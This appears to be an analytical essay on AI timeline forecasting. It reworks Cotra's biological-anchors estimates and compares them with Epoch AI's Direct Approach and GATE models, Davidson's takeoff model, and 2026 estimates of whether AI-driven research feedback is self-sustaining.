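|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Earlier | The event, and with it model size and horizon length | Changed question, at least in part |
| The model need not learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Horizon length | Follows from the lower bar |
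| Scaled-up language models get their own anchor | Earlier | Weights on the requirements | Corrected error |
| Spending and research respond to progress | Earlier | Growth rates | Corrected error |
| Deep learning kept scaling | Earlier | Confidence in the method | Evidence |
| Benchmark scores rose quickly | Earlier | Nothing specific | Evidence |
| A dollar bought more computation in 2020 | Earlier | Starting supply | Mostly corrected error |
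| Large networks need more data | Later | Requirement | Evidence |
| Language models had few commercial uses | Later | Nothing specific | Evidence |
| A $1 billion run by 2025 looked less likely | Later | Spending | Evidence |

In 2020, Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought the model would only need to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering. If the field were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI developers who made progress ten times as fast would shorten that to one year. A model that automates one field can presumably be smaller than one that automates all of them.

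The lower bar also shortened the effective horizon length. She had expected a long horizon mainly because a transformative model might need to learn new skills efficiently. To train this ability, called meta-learning, a developer would have the model master one unfamiliar skill after another, and each complete attempt would count as a single training example. If a person needs hours to learn the skill, each example takes hours too. This had raised her median horizon to several subjective hours.

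An AI that only has to speed up AI research might not need meta-learning. Developers have plenty of code to train it on, including their own, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind it. The compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, so shortening the horizon from three hours to 32 seconds lowers the requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude. At the original growth rate of 3.6x a year, that brings the date forward by about four and a half years.

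No observation prompted this change. Cotra had seen little evidence that meta-learning was starting to need less compute. She didn't count few-shot learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from a few examples, because a person could pick up the same pattern almost immediately. She would have counted a model that trained on several video games and then learned to play a new one decently in a few hours. The shorter horizon therefore depends on the lower bar, and a reader who rejects it should restore the long horizon too.

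The separate anchor for language models corrects an omission. The short-horizon anchor of 2020 spread the horizon evenly, on a log scale, between one second and 1,000 seconds, with a typical value of 32. A language model's horizon is about one second. Cotra now gave significant weight to the possibility that TAI takes about as much computation as a language model scaled up to roughly brain size, which she had thought of in 2020 but hadn't found very salient. The 2020 formula puts that amount at 10^31/32, or about 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

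She didn't publish new weights for all the anchors, so the weights in this example are invented. Suppose she moved the long-horizon anchor's entire 15%, and five percentage points from the medium-horizon anchor, to the new one. If each anchor is treated as a single value at its median, the overall median falls from 3 × 10^34 to 10^33 FLOP. At 3.6x growth per year, this judgement about weights alone brings the forecast forward by 2.7 years.

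The compute required with 2020 methods does not depend on how spending and research respond to AI progress. Cotra had forecast spending and research by extending simple trend lines. She later expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research and AI systems to do some of the research themselves. In 2020 she had already listed modeling these effects as a possible improvement to her forecast.

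The continued success of scaling is evidence that the methods of 2020 can produce TAI, but it can't have changed Cotra's forecast much. Her 2020 model gave an 80% chance that those methods would produce TAI if scaled up enough. Suppose that, if this were false, there was a 30% chance that progress would visibly stall within two years. Since it didn't stall, the 80% rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 85%. If everything else stays the same, a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 becomes 16%.

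Progress on benchmarks is harder to weigh because the model made no prediction about it. Cotra had based the requirement on brains, and knowing a brain's size is little help in predicting how well a 2022 network should do on a mathematics test, so she couldn't calculate a likelihood ratio from the model. She noted that scores had risen faster than professional forecasters expected, but was unsure how much that should count. One commenter pointed out that the records on two of the main benchmarks came from fairly simple, mostly known techniques combined with massive computation. If so, the records are better evidence that scaling is powerful than that research is moving fast.

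One of her reasons for later dates was the shortage of useful products, which surprised her somewhat. She took it as a sign that language models were less impressive than they had seemed, or that turning a capable model into economic value was harder than she had believed. Three months before ChatGPT came out, a commenter suggested instead that large companies were holding their models back for fear of a scandal. If that was the main cause, the shortage was weak evidence about capability.

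### What the hardware correction is worth

Cotra had estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) lists three reasons why this was too low. Cotra had used Nvidia's V100 chip as her reference, but the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, but big companies pay two to three times less. And she had assumed that developers use a third of a chip's capacity, but utilization had since improved to about half. Cotra multiplied these corrections (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5) to get about 9.4, which raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

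The faster effective compute grows, the fewer years this correction is worth.

| Growth in effective compute | Yearly factor | Years gained from 9.4x |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, according to Astral Codex Ten | 10.7x | 0.9 |
| Forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6x | 1.7 |
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.4x to 2.6x | 2.3 to 2.6 |
| Superforecasters' rates | 2.0x | 3.3 |
| Falling hardware prices alone | 1.3x | 8.1 |

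The superforecasters are generalists with strong track records who took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar reports that they expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years, and the computation needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years. The three rates multiply to 2.0x a year.

At Cotra's own rates, the correction explains about two years of the ten-year shift in her median. The first two parts of the correction, which together make up a factor of 6.25, fix mistakes about 2020. She already knew about the A100, and large buyers were already getting discounts. The better utilization is new evidence if it came after 2020, but then she may have counted it twice, because her price trend already predicted a 1.7x improvement over two years and was meant to include gains specific to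 machine learning.

According to Hadshar, Cotra also came to think a $1 billion training run by 2025 was less likely. If the largest run instead cost $300 million, her conservative estimate, supply would be 3.3 times lower. At 3.6x growth, that would offset 0.9 years of the correction, about half of the total.

Cotra changed the starting price of computation but not the rate at which it falls, and the rate could matter more. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* cites a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which computation per dollar doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for faster 16-bit arithmetic. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years lies between these. Over twenty years, the slower rate gives a 23-fold improvement and the faster rate 2,200-fold. The choice of arithmetic can therefore shift the forecast of computation per dollar by two orders of magnitude, compared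 with one for Cotra's correction to the starting price.

### When a lower bar revises the forecast

Cotra originally forecast the arrival of tenfold faster economic growth. If she was still forecasting that event in 2022, her claim about AI research described how it would happen. Developers would automate AI research, their AI systems would quickly produce better ones that can automate science, and growth would follow. That is a proper revision, because it gives a new reason to expect the same event earlier. If she meant that TAI has arrived once AI research is automated, she had replaced the event with one that is easier to reach. Her text supports both readings, since she called automating AI research a lower bar but also described the steps from there to explosive growth.

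The difference in dates depends on how much the automated researchers speed things up. Suppose that automating AI research takes three orders of magnitude less computation than automating science. At 3.6x growth, developers get there 5.4 years earlier. If progress then continues s times as fast as before, the date for automated science moves forward by

5.4 × (1 − 1/s) years

With a tenfold speedup this is 4.9 years, so it hardly matters which event the forecaster means. With a twofold speedup it is 2.7 years, but a forecaster who has switched events will still report the full 5.4.

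A commenter on Cotra's update doubted that the speedup would be large, because experiments need computation, record-setting work needs a lot of it, and human labour may therefore not be the main constraint. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast AI researchers would only double the pace. Cotra expected coding models to automate more and more of the work, perhaps quite rapidly but without a sudden jump, though this doesn't settle how much computation will limit them.

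Going from automated science to faster growth adds a further delay. Another commenter argued that transforming the economy would mean letting AI make management decisions without human approval, and that governments might restrict this as they have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. Such rules could hold back growth for years without stopping a company from automating its own research.

Forecasters can give these events very different probabilities. The XPT superforecasters gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, but only a 3.75% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by then. Hadshar warns that some of their answers are inconsistent with each other, so the ratio between the two figures shouldn't be trusted much. Still, a forecaster with these figures who switched from predicting the growth to predicting artificial general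 intelligence would more than triple her probability without any new evidence.

Forecasting the easier event is reasonable if that event is what matters for a decision. Someone worried about losing control of AI development may care more about automated research than about economic growth. But the old forecast needs redoing for the new event before anyone compares the two. Suppose, using a made-up figure, that in 2020 Cotra would have given a 25% chance that AI research would be automated by 2036. Going from 25% to 35% multiplies the odds by 1.6, so the remaining factor of 1.9 in her 3.05-fold update would come from the change of event. She published no such 2020 figure, and without one, the full 3.05 can't be treated purely as the weight of evidence. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* nevertheless lists both 2050 and 2040 as her 50% dates for TAI, under the same label.

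### Why the Chinchilla result could move the date either way

In 2020, Cotra assumed that a network's need for data grows with the 0.8 power of its parameter count. The 2022 Chinchilla result was that developers get the best performance from a given amount of computation by increasing data in direct proportion to parameters. She counted this as a reason to expect transformative AI later.

Cotra's method fixes the size of the network at about 3 × 10^14 parameters, based on the brain. If large networks need more data than she thought, training a network of that size takes more compute.

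How much more data the new rule requires depends on the model size at which it agrees with the old one. If they agree at the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, then at brain size (3 × 10^14 parameters) the new rule requires (3 × 10^14 / 1.75 × 10^11)^0.2, or 4.4 times as much data. That delays the forecast date by 1.2 years at 3.6x annual growth. But GPT-3 was trained on too little data for its size. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a brain-sized network needs 6 × 10^15 data points, whereas a commenter gives the 2020 report's median as 2.2 × 10^13. The requirement rises about 270-fold and the date moves 4.4 years later, which more than cancels the hardware correction.

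A commenter objected that discovering a more efficient training method can only bring TAI closer, because developers can still train networks the old way. Another replied that both conclusions can follow, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. If she thinks a brain-sized network becomes transformative once it has roughly the optimal amount of training, a higher estimate of that amount moves her forecast later. If she thinks TAI requires a certain level of performance, a more efficient method reaches that level sooner. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the compute saving at 3.7x, equivalent to about one year of growth at the same rate.

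The objector accepted the logic but asked why anyone would hold the network's size fixed. Brains and computers are subject to different constraints. A child who needs twice as long to grow up is more likely to die before having children, so evolution may have favored enlarging the brain over lengthening its training. If so, a smaller network trained on much more data might match the brain. On this view, the Chinchilla result is a reason to lower the compute requirement.

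One reply to this is that the brain may learn better than today's networks, in which case rules measured on the networks would not apply to it. One commenter argued that a larger network learns faster from the same new data, and that learning quickly is much of what makes people intelligent. Data may also run out. Nostalgebraist estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, less than even the 2020 report's median, although video, audio and private text would add to this.

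Cotra's own figures count against treating the brain as a network with the best possible amount of training. If each of the 10^9 seconds in thirty years counts as one data point, as it does in her formula with a one-second horizon, a brain gets one data point for every 300,000 parameters. The old rule called for about one per 14 parameters and the Chinchilla ratio is 20 per parameter. The brain is nowhere near either, so the new rule can't have shown that a brain-sized network needs more training to do what a brain does. (Counting the raw bits that reach the senses gives far more data, and a commenter put it at 10^15 bits, but then most of it is highly repetitive.)

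The objection therefore seems right about any fixed level of performance, which is what a forecast of TAI concerns. Cotra's update is consistent with her model, but it depends on the model's weakest assumption, that the right network size can be inferred from the brain. A forecaster who is unsure could give both versions some weight. With equal weights, the forecast moves 0.1 to 1.7 years later on average, much less than the headline result might suggest.

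### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu set out in 2023, avoids this dispute because it doesn't use the brain as a reference point. It estimates how much training compute a language model needs before its text is practically indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a given task, such as writing a scientific paper. A model that reaches this point can presumably do the task. A model trained with less compute might also do the task without passing for a person, so the estimate is an upper limit on the requirement.

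The calculation uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because human writing is partly unpredictable. Call the rest R. It is also the average amount of evidence per token that an ideal judge gets when deciding whether a text came from a person or the model. To reach odds of 10 to 1, the judge needs ln(10), or 2.3 units of evidence, and therefore 2.3/R tokens. Real people are worse judges and need more text, so the formula includes a slowdown factor s:

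tokens needed to tell = 2.3 × s / R

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, fits a formula for the loss. Under that formula, R falls roughly as the 0.15 power of training computation when data and parameters are in the best proportion. At Chinchilla's 6 × 10^23 FLOP, R is about 0.24. An ideal judge would then need about ten tokens, and a person with a slowdown of 50 would need about 480, roughly a page. For that person to need 10,000 tokens, the length of a paper, R has to fall 21-fold. Each tenfold increase in computation lowers R by a factor of only 1.42, so computation has to grow by 8.6 orders of magnitude, to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That lies between Cotra's short-horizon and genome anchors.

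The slowdown of 50 is an illustration, and the estimated requirement depends heavily on it. With a slowdown of 10, the requirement is about 10^37 FLOP, close to the long-horizon anchor, which moves the date by about eight years at 3.6x growth. Task length matters just as much, since a task ten times as long needs 6.5 more orders of magnitude of compute. Cotra's horizon length is similar, but making the horizon ten times as long raises the requirement only tenfold.

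Because the Direct Approach fixes performance, a more efficient training recipe always lowers its compute requirement. But the required training run may not be feasible. In the example with 2 × 10^32 FLOP, the best ratio of tokens to parameters requires more than 10^17 tokens, tens of thousands of times the public text that Nostalgebraist counted. The formula also has to hold for more than eight orders of magnitude of compute beyond Chinchilla, and raising the exponent from 0.15 to 0.18 lowers the requirement more than tenfold.

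Researchers could measure the slowdown factor by giving people texts of different lengths and counting how often they recognise the model's writing. They could also train larger models and check whether the loss follows the predicted curve. A forecaster who uses the Direct Approach can therefore revise much of the requirement using experiments, whereas Cotra had to set the horizon length for TAI largely by judgement.

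## Should the model include automated AI research and limits on growth?

Changing how a model connects the compute requirement to measured growth rates can change the forecast date, even if those inputs stay the same. Cotra's 2020 model set growth in advance, regardless of what AI could do by then. A model can instead let AI progress speed up spending and research, as Cotra later expected, and let shortages of money, power or chips slow them down.

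### Davidson's model

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson kept Cotra's framework but made progress in hardware and algorithms depend on research spending, which he expected to grow faster as AI became more valuable. He also assumed that AI systems would take over part of the research before they could do all of it.

Davidson's milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that a company could profitably hand the task to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His median estimate of the compute required is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, would need 10,000 times less compute. The model's code sets the requirements for other percentages.

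| Share of cognitive tasks AI can do | Training requirement, FLOP with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Automation begins | 10^30 |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 |
| 100% | 10^36 |

Once developers can afford 10^30 FLOP, AI takes over some tasks in hardware and software research, and people move to the remaining ones. This speeds up research, so developers reach the next level sooner. When AI can do about 6% of all cognitive tasks, investors notice and spending rises faster.

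Davidson's simulations gave a median of about 2043, compared with Cotra's 2052, even though his requirement is higher than most of her anchors. (His original settings gave 2040, but without the simulation over uncertain inputs.) The simplified formula gives a rough estimate of how much the new structure changes the date. At a constant 2.5x a year, the rate in the model's default settings, growing 13 orders of magnitude from 10^23 to 10^36 FLOP takes 33 years, until about 2053. The responses of spending and research therefore bring the date forward by about ten years.

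Some of this depends on the shape of the automation curve, for which there is little evidence. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10^39 FLOP, 1,000 times more than she thought, but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10^32. The code then lowers the requirement for 5% of tasks from 4 × 10^30 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, even though what she learned about hard tasks gave her no reason to think that easy ones need less computation. As a result, the investment boom comes about two and a half years earlier.

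Davidson also reports that, with the difficulty of AGI held constant, shortening the period between 20% and 100% automation by two years delays AGI by three years, because useful AI has less time to help with the research. This follows within the model, but evidence about the period's length may also change other inputs. For example, a forecaster who discovers that many tasks are hard to automate may conclude both that the period will be longer and that AI will be less useful in research, so AGI could come later even though the period is longer.

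### When the feedback sustains itself

The equation behind these models comes from the economics of innovation. In its simplest form it is

yearly growth of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is less than one if researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. If β is positive, progress gets harder as A rises, because researchers have already found the easy improvements. Growth then slows if research effort stays constant.

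If AI does the research and research effort is proportional to A^k, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(kλ − β). When kλ/β is greater than one, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. When it is less than one, improvements come more and more slowly unless something else adds effort.

For example, suppose λ and β are both one, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long each further doubling takes if effort stays constant during each doubling.

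| Research effort after each doubling | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |
| 1.5x | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 | 38 | 9.6 years |
| 2x | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 2.5x | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.4 years |

In the last row, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, so even infinitely many would take only 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, though physical limits would prevent this. In the 1.5x row, the feedback doesn't sustain itself, but it still reduces the wait from 31 years to less than ten. A forecast may therefore need to include automated AI research even if the feedback won't sustain itself.

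Diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if the amount of work grows fast enough. More people can work in parallel, and shared methods reduce how much each has to redo.

### GATE and feedback through the economy

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy. The model's core is what Epoch AI calls an automation feedback loop, in which investment buys computation, computation automates tasks, automation raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. GATE uses the growth equation above for both hardware and software, but R measures only the money spent on research, not how much of the research AI does. AI therefore speeds up research only by making more investment possible or worthwhile, whereas in Davidson's model AI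 labour also contributes to research directly.

GATE includes more limits on growth. The faster investors try to expand the world's stock of computation, the more disproportionately expensive it becomes, because factories take years to build. The stock also loses about 30% of its capacity a year. Progress in algorithms and hardware slows gradually as it approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is six orders of magnitude above today's efficiency, the growth rate has halved by the time efficiency has risen three orders of magnitude. If algorithms initially improve 3x a year, that rise takes 8.7 years, compared with 6.3 if they kept improving at that rate until they reached the ceiling.

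Heat also limits computation, since computers warm the planet. *GATE* puts this limit at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, based on using 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. That is 200 times Davidson's total requirement, so it hardly affects when AGI arrives. *GATE* lists a more immediate limit, moving data between chips, among its omissions. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argued in 2024 that this could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP, however many chips a developer owns.

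In the simplified formula, with physical compute growing at 3.6x a year and algorithms improving at 3x, effective compute covers the 13 orders of magnitude by about 2033, in a training run of about 10^30 physical FLOP. Limiting physical compute to 10^31 FLOP per run would therefore make no difference. A limit of 10^28 would stop physical growth in 2029, and algorithms would have to supply the other eight orders of magnitude. Improving at 3x a year from 2020, they would do so in about 2037.

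GATE's results also need care because the model chooses the investment that would maximise the value of everyone's future consumption. With the default settings, that means immediately spending 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise predictions. A date from GATE is an estimate of how soon automation could come if the world invested on that scale, so it shouldn't replace a forecast based on what companies actually spend.

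### How strong is the feedback in 2026?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated whether AI research could already accelerate without any growth in researchers or computation. They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, both as logarithms. With efficiency and effort each growing about 3x a year, it is 1.
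- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. A tenfold gain is worth about 15 points.
- The response of research to capability is how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the index. Nobody has measured this directly.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is more than one. For that to happen, the missing quantity has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

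For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues used the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear gain from using AI on engineering tasks. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with a later model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.56. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

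They think 4x is very likely an overestimate. In a 2026 survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4x to 2x. Using 2x instead gives 4% per point and a product of 0.28.

The return to research is also uncertain, and the answer depends heavily on it. In the next table, effort always grows at 3x a year, while algorithmic progress varies over part of the range discussed earlier.

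| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Product with a 4x gain | Product with a 2x gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.63 | 24% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3x | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10x | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year and the reported 4x gain would together put the product above one. The finding that the feedback is too weak is therefore wrong only if both of these high estimates are right, and the 4x figure comes from people guessing their own productivity. This makes the finding fairly secure as a description of the last two years, but less so as a prediction.

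Cunningham and colleagues expect research to become more responsive to capability. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and if the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold. They cite several signs of growing usefulness. Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

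None of these figures measures algorithmic progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure suggests that AI does much more of the work, but it also means that research effort is growing faster than 3x a year. Unless algorithmic progress has sped up as well, the return to research has fallen.

Forecasts should include feedback even when it is below the threshold. If the product x stays constant and other inputs to research keep growing, the logarithmic growth rate eventually rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). Algorithmic progress of 3x a year then becomes 4.6x if x is 0.28 and 12x if x is 0.56. Suppose effective compute grew 10.7x a year from 2020 to 2026, which leaves 6.8 of Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude. Growth would cover the rest by about 2033 without extra feedback, by 2032 if x is 0.28, and by 2030 if x is 0.56.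 This calculation exaggerates the gain because it assumes the faster growth starts immediately, but it also leaves out that larger training runs make AI better at research.

### Experiments that labour can't replace

AI labour may not speed up research much if a shortage of computation limits experiments, as a commenter on Cotra's update argued. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its research computation on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on other work, mostly experiments.

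How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that labs choose their inputs sensibly, so a 1% increase in an input raises effort by a percentage equal to that input's share of spending. By an older estimate, researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and experiments stay the same, total effort rises by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 3% per index point, and the product falls from 0.56 to 0.19.

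The share stays at a third only if labour can partly replace experiments. If research needs both in fairly fixed proportions, the gain is smaller and has an upper limit. The right-hand column uses a standard formula for such inputs:

effort = (1/3 × labour^ρ + 2/3 × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with ρ set to −0.5 as an illustration.

| Increase in labour | Effort if the share stays at a third | Effort with ρ = −0.5 |
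|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| 10x | 2.2x | 1.7x |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.25x |

In the right-hand column, no number of AI researchers could speed up research by more than 2.25x without more chips. Progress would then depend on how quickly labs add computation for experiments. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computation. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

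The bottleneck may be weaker than the calculation above implies, because that calculation treats AI purely as additional labour, whereas better researchers also waste fewer experiments. The stock of AI chips is also growing about 3.3x a year. So for now the need for experiments mainly limits how far AI can outpace the growth of computation, and it becomes more serious if that growth slows.

AI may also help with only some kinds of research. Suppose two parts of training each account for half the computation, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total computation falls to 0.5 + 0.05, or 55%, a 1.8x gain in efficiency. Even an infinite improvement in that part would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, particularly where researchers can check results easily. They also warn that AI could get much better at optimising algorithms without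 improving as much at the work that drives economic growth. This matters for forecasts of TAI because Cotra defined TAI by economic growth.

### Money, power and chips

Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital, slow growth in the wider economy and local opposition as possible limits on computation. Training computation can't grow at several times the rate of the economy forever, because developers would eventually need the economy's entire output. Local opponents stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, they stopped projects worth $85 billion, about a sixth of what investors have committed to Stargate alone, so cancellations on this scale would slow construction but not end it.

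How much a slowdown delays the forecast date depends on when it starts and whether algorithmic progress slows too. In the next table, effective compute grows 10.7x a year from 2020 towards Davidson's 13 orders of magnitude, until spending stops rising. After that, physical compute grows only 1.3x a year, as hardware gets cheaper.

| Growth of physical compute slows | Algorithms continue at 3x | Algorithms slow to 1.7x | Algorithms slow to 1.3x |
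|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2033 | – | – |
| From 2030 | 2035 | 2038 | 2042 |
| From 2028 | 2036 | 2042 | 2049 |

The 1.7x follows from the shares above. If labour makes up a third of research effort and keeps growing at 3x, while experiments make up the rest and their growth slows to 1.3x, total effort grows by 3^(1/3) × 1.3^(2/3), or 1.7x. With a return to research of 1, algorithms improve at the same rate. The 1.3x applies if all algorithmic gains depend on larger training runs.

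The table shows why forecasters who agree on today's growth rates can disagree by more than a decade. If the spending boom lasts until 2033, the slowdown makes no difference to the forecast. If the boom ends in 2028, forecasts can differ by 13 years depending only on how much the slowdown affects algorithmic progress. Measurements of past progress don't show how large that effect is, because physical compute has grown quickly throughout the period they cover.

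Data may also limit progress. *GATE* leaves data out and says this could make the model's dates too early, especially for tasks where AI has to learn from physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, the pace of algorithmic progress depends partly on how cheaply developers can make more good data. AI could help make that data, so it isn't clear that data would remain a bottleneck.

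Another delay comes after the training run. Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. But he expected companies to take around ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming the AI does what its developers intend. He expected regulation to slow adoption less in AI research than elsewhere. Davidson's date is for when AI becomes capable of the tasks, so a forecaster who wants the date of tenfold economic growth has to add at least part of this delay.

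### Pauses and conditional forecasts

A deliberate pause may shift a compute-based forecast by less than the length of the pause. If a company stops training for a few weeks while chip makers keep producing and researchers keep working, the year in which a developer can afford the necessary training run doesn't change. The pause delays TAI only if the company would otherwise have trained the transformative model in those weeks and no competitor does so instead. A year-long halt to experiments and investment across the industry would delay TAI by about a year, or longer if investors lost interest.

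Governments could impose such a halt or slow progress indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues think the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos, after an earlier hands-off approach, is a reason to give political barriers more weight. They add that even minor obstacles to releasing models would reduce revenue and therefore the money for more computation.

Many forecasters leave such decisions out by making the forecast conditional. Davidson's best guess that AI would go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year assumes that humanity doesn't choose to go slower. His probabilities for how long the earlier stages will take assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Such forecasts are useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what would happen otherwise. To get an unconditional forecast, one has to put the other case back in:

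P(TAI by 2036) = P(no slowdown) × P(TAI by 2036 given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(TAI by 2036 given a slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster thinks TAI by 2036 has a 50% chance without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 40% chance. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15%, or 36%. If she published 50% last year and publishes 36% now, she may have learned nothing new about AI and only stopped assuming that there would be no slowdown.

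"No slowdown" can also mean either that nobody is allowed to intervene or that nobody happens to. The probability of TAI differs between the two because governments are more likely to act when AI looks close. Suppose that TAI would come by 2036 in half of all cases if nobody intervened, and that governments intervene in 60% of those cases but in only 10% of the others. Among the cases in which nobody intervenes, TAI comes by 2036 in only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.45), or 31%. This is the probability to use in the formula above, although a policymaker asking what would happen without regulation should be given the 50%.

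### Adding one side only

Adding a mechanism that can only speed up progress makes the forecast date earlier, and adding one that can only slow progress makes it later. A forecaster who knows she has left out both kinds but models only one can predict the direction of her revision before she starts. Under the zero-expectation rule, she should already have allowed for that revision in her forecast.

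She also can't work out the two effects separately and add them. The next table combines the feedback from a twofold productivity gain with a slowdown in physical compute that starts in 2028 and slows research to match (the 1.7x case).

| | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No extra feedback | 2033 | 2042 |
| Feedback with a product of 0.28 | 2032 | 2038 |

Feedback alone brings the date forward by one year, and the slowdown alone delays it by nine, to 2042. Adding the two effects would give 2041, but the model with both gives 2038. Slower growth gives AI more time to contribute, so the same feedback brings the date forward by four years instead of one. If experiments become a tighter bottleneck as growth in computation slows, though, the feedback will weaken, and the true date will lie between 2038 and 2042.

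Davidson adjusted his simulation results for sudden jumps in progress, which his model excluded, and for obstacles to developing and deploying AI, some of which it left out. *GATE* also lists omissions that could bias its forecasts in either direction. Leaving out data could make its dates too early, while leaving out AI's help with research in other fields could make its projected growth too slow. But a forecaster still has to estimate how much each omission changes the results.

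She also has to check what the measured trend already includes. Researchers have used AI coding tools for several years, and algorithms have been getting harder to improve for even longer. A growth rate measured up to 2026 includes both effects at their past strength, so if she starts from that rate, she should adjust only for the change she expects in each. If she starts from 3x a year and adds the whole contribution of AI researchers, she counts part of that contribution twice. She also double-counts if she subtracts for diminishing returns that the 3x already reflects.

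## Do unknown future methods justify an earlier date?

Cotra and Davidson both estimated how much compute TAI would require with the methods of 2020. A forecaster may expect researchers to find something better, without knowing what, and move her date earlier for that reason alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued along these lines in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long attack on Cotra's report written as an invented dialogue. He made up the lines he gave to Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters, so they show which objections he anticipated but aren't evidence of what those people think.

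### Yudkowsky's argument

According to Yudkowsky, the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computation, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how much a given advance reduces the computation needed.

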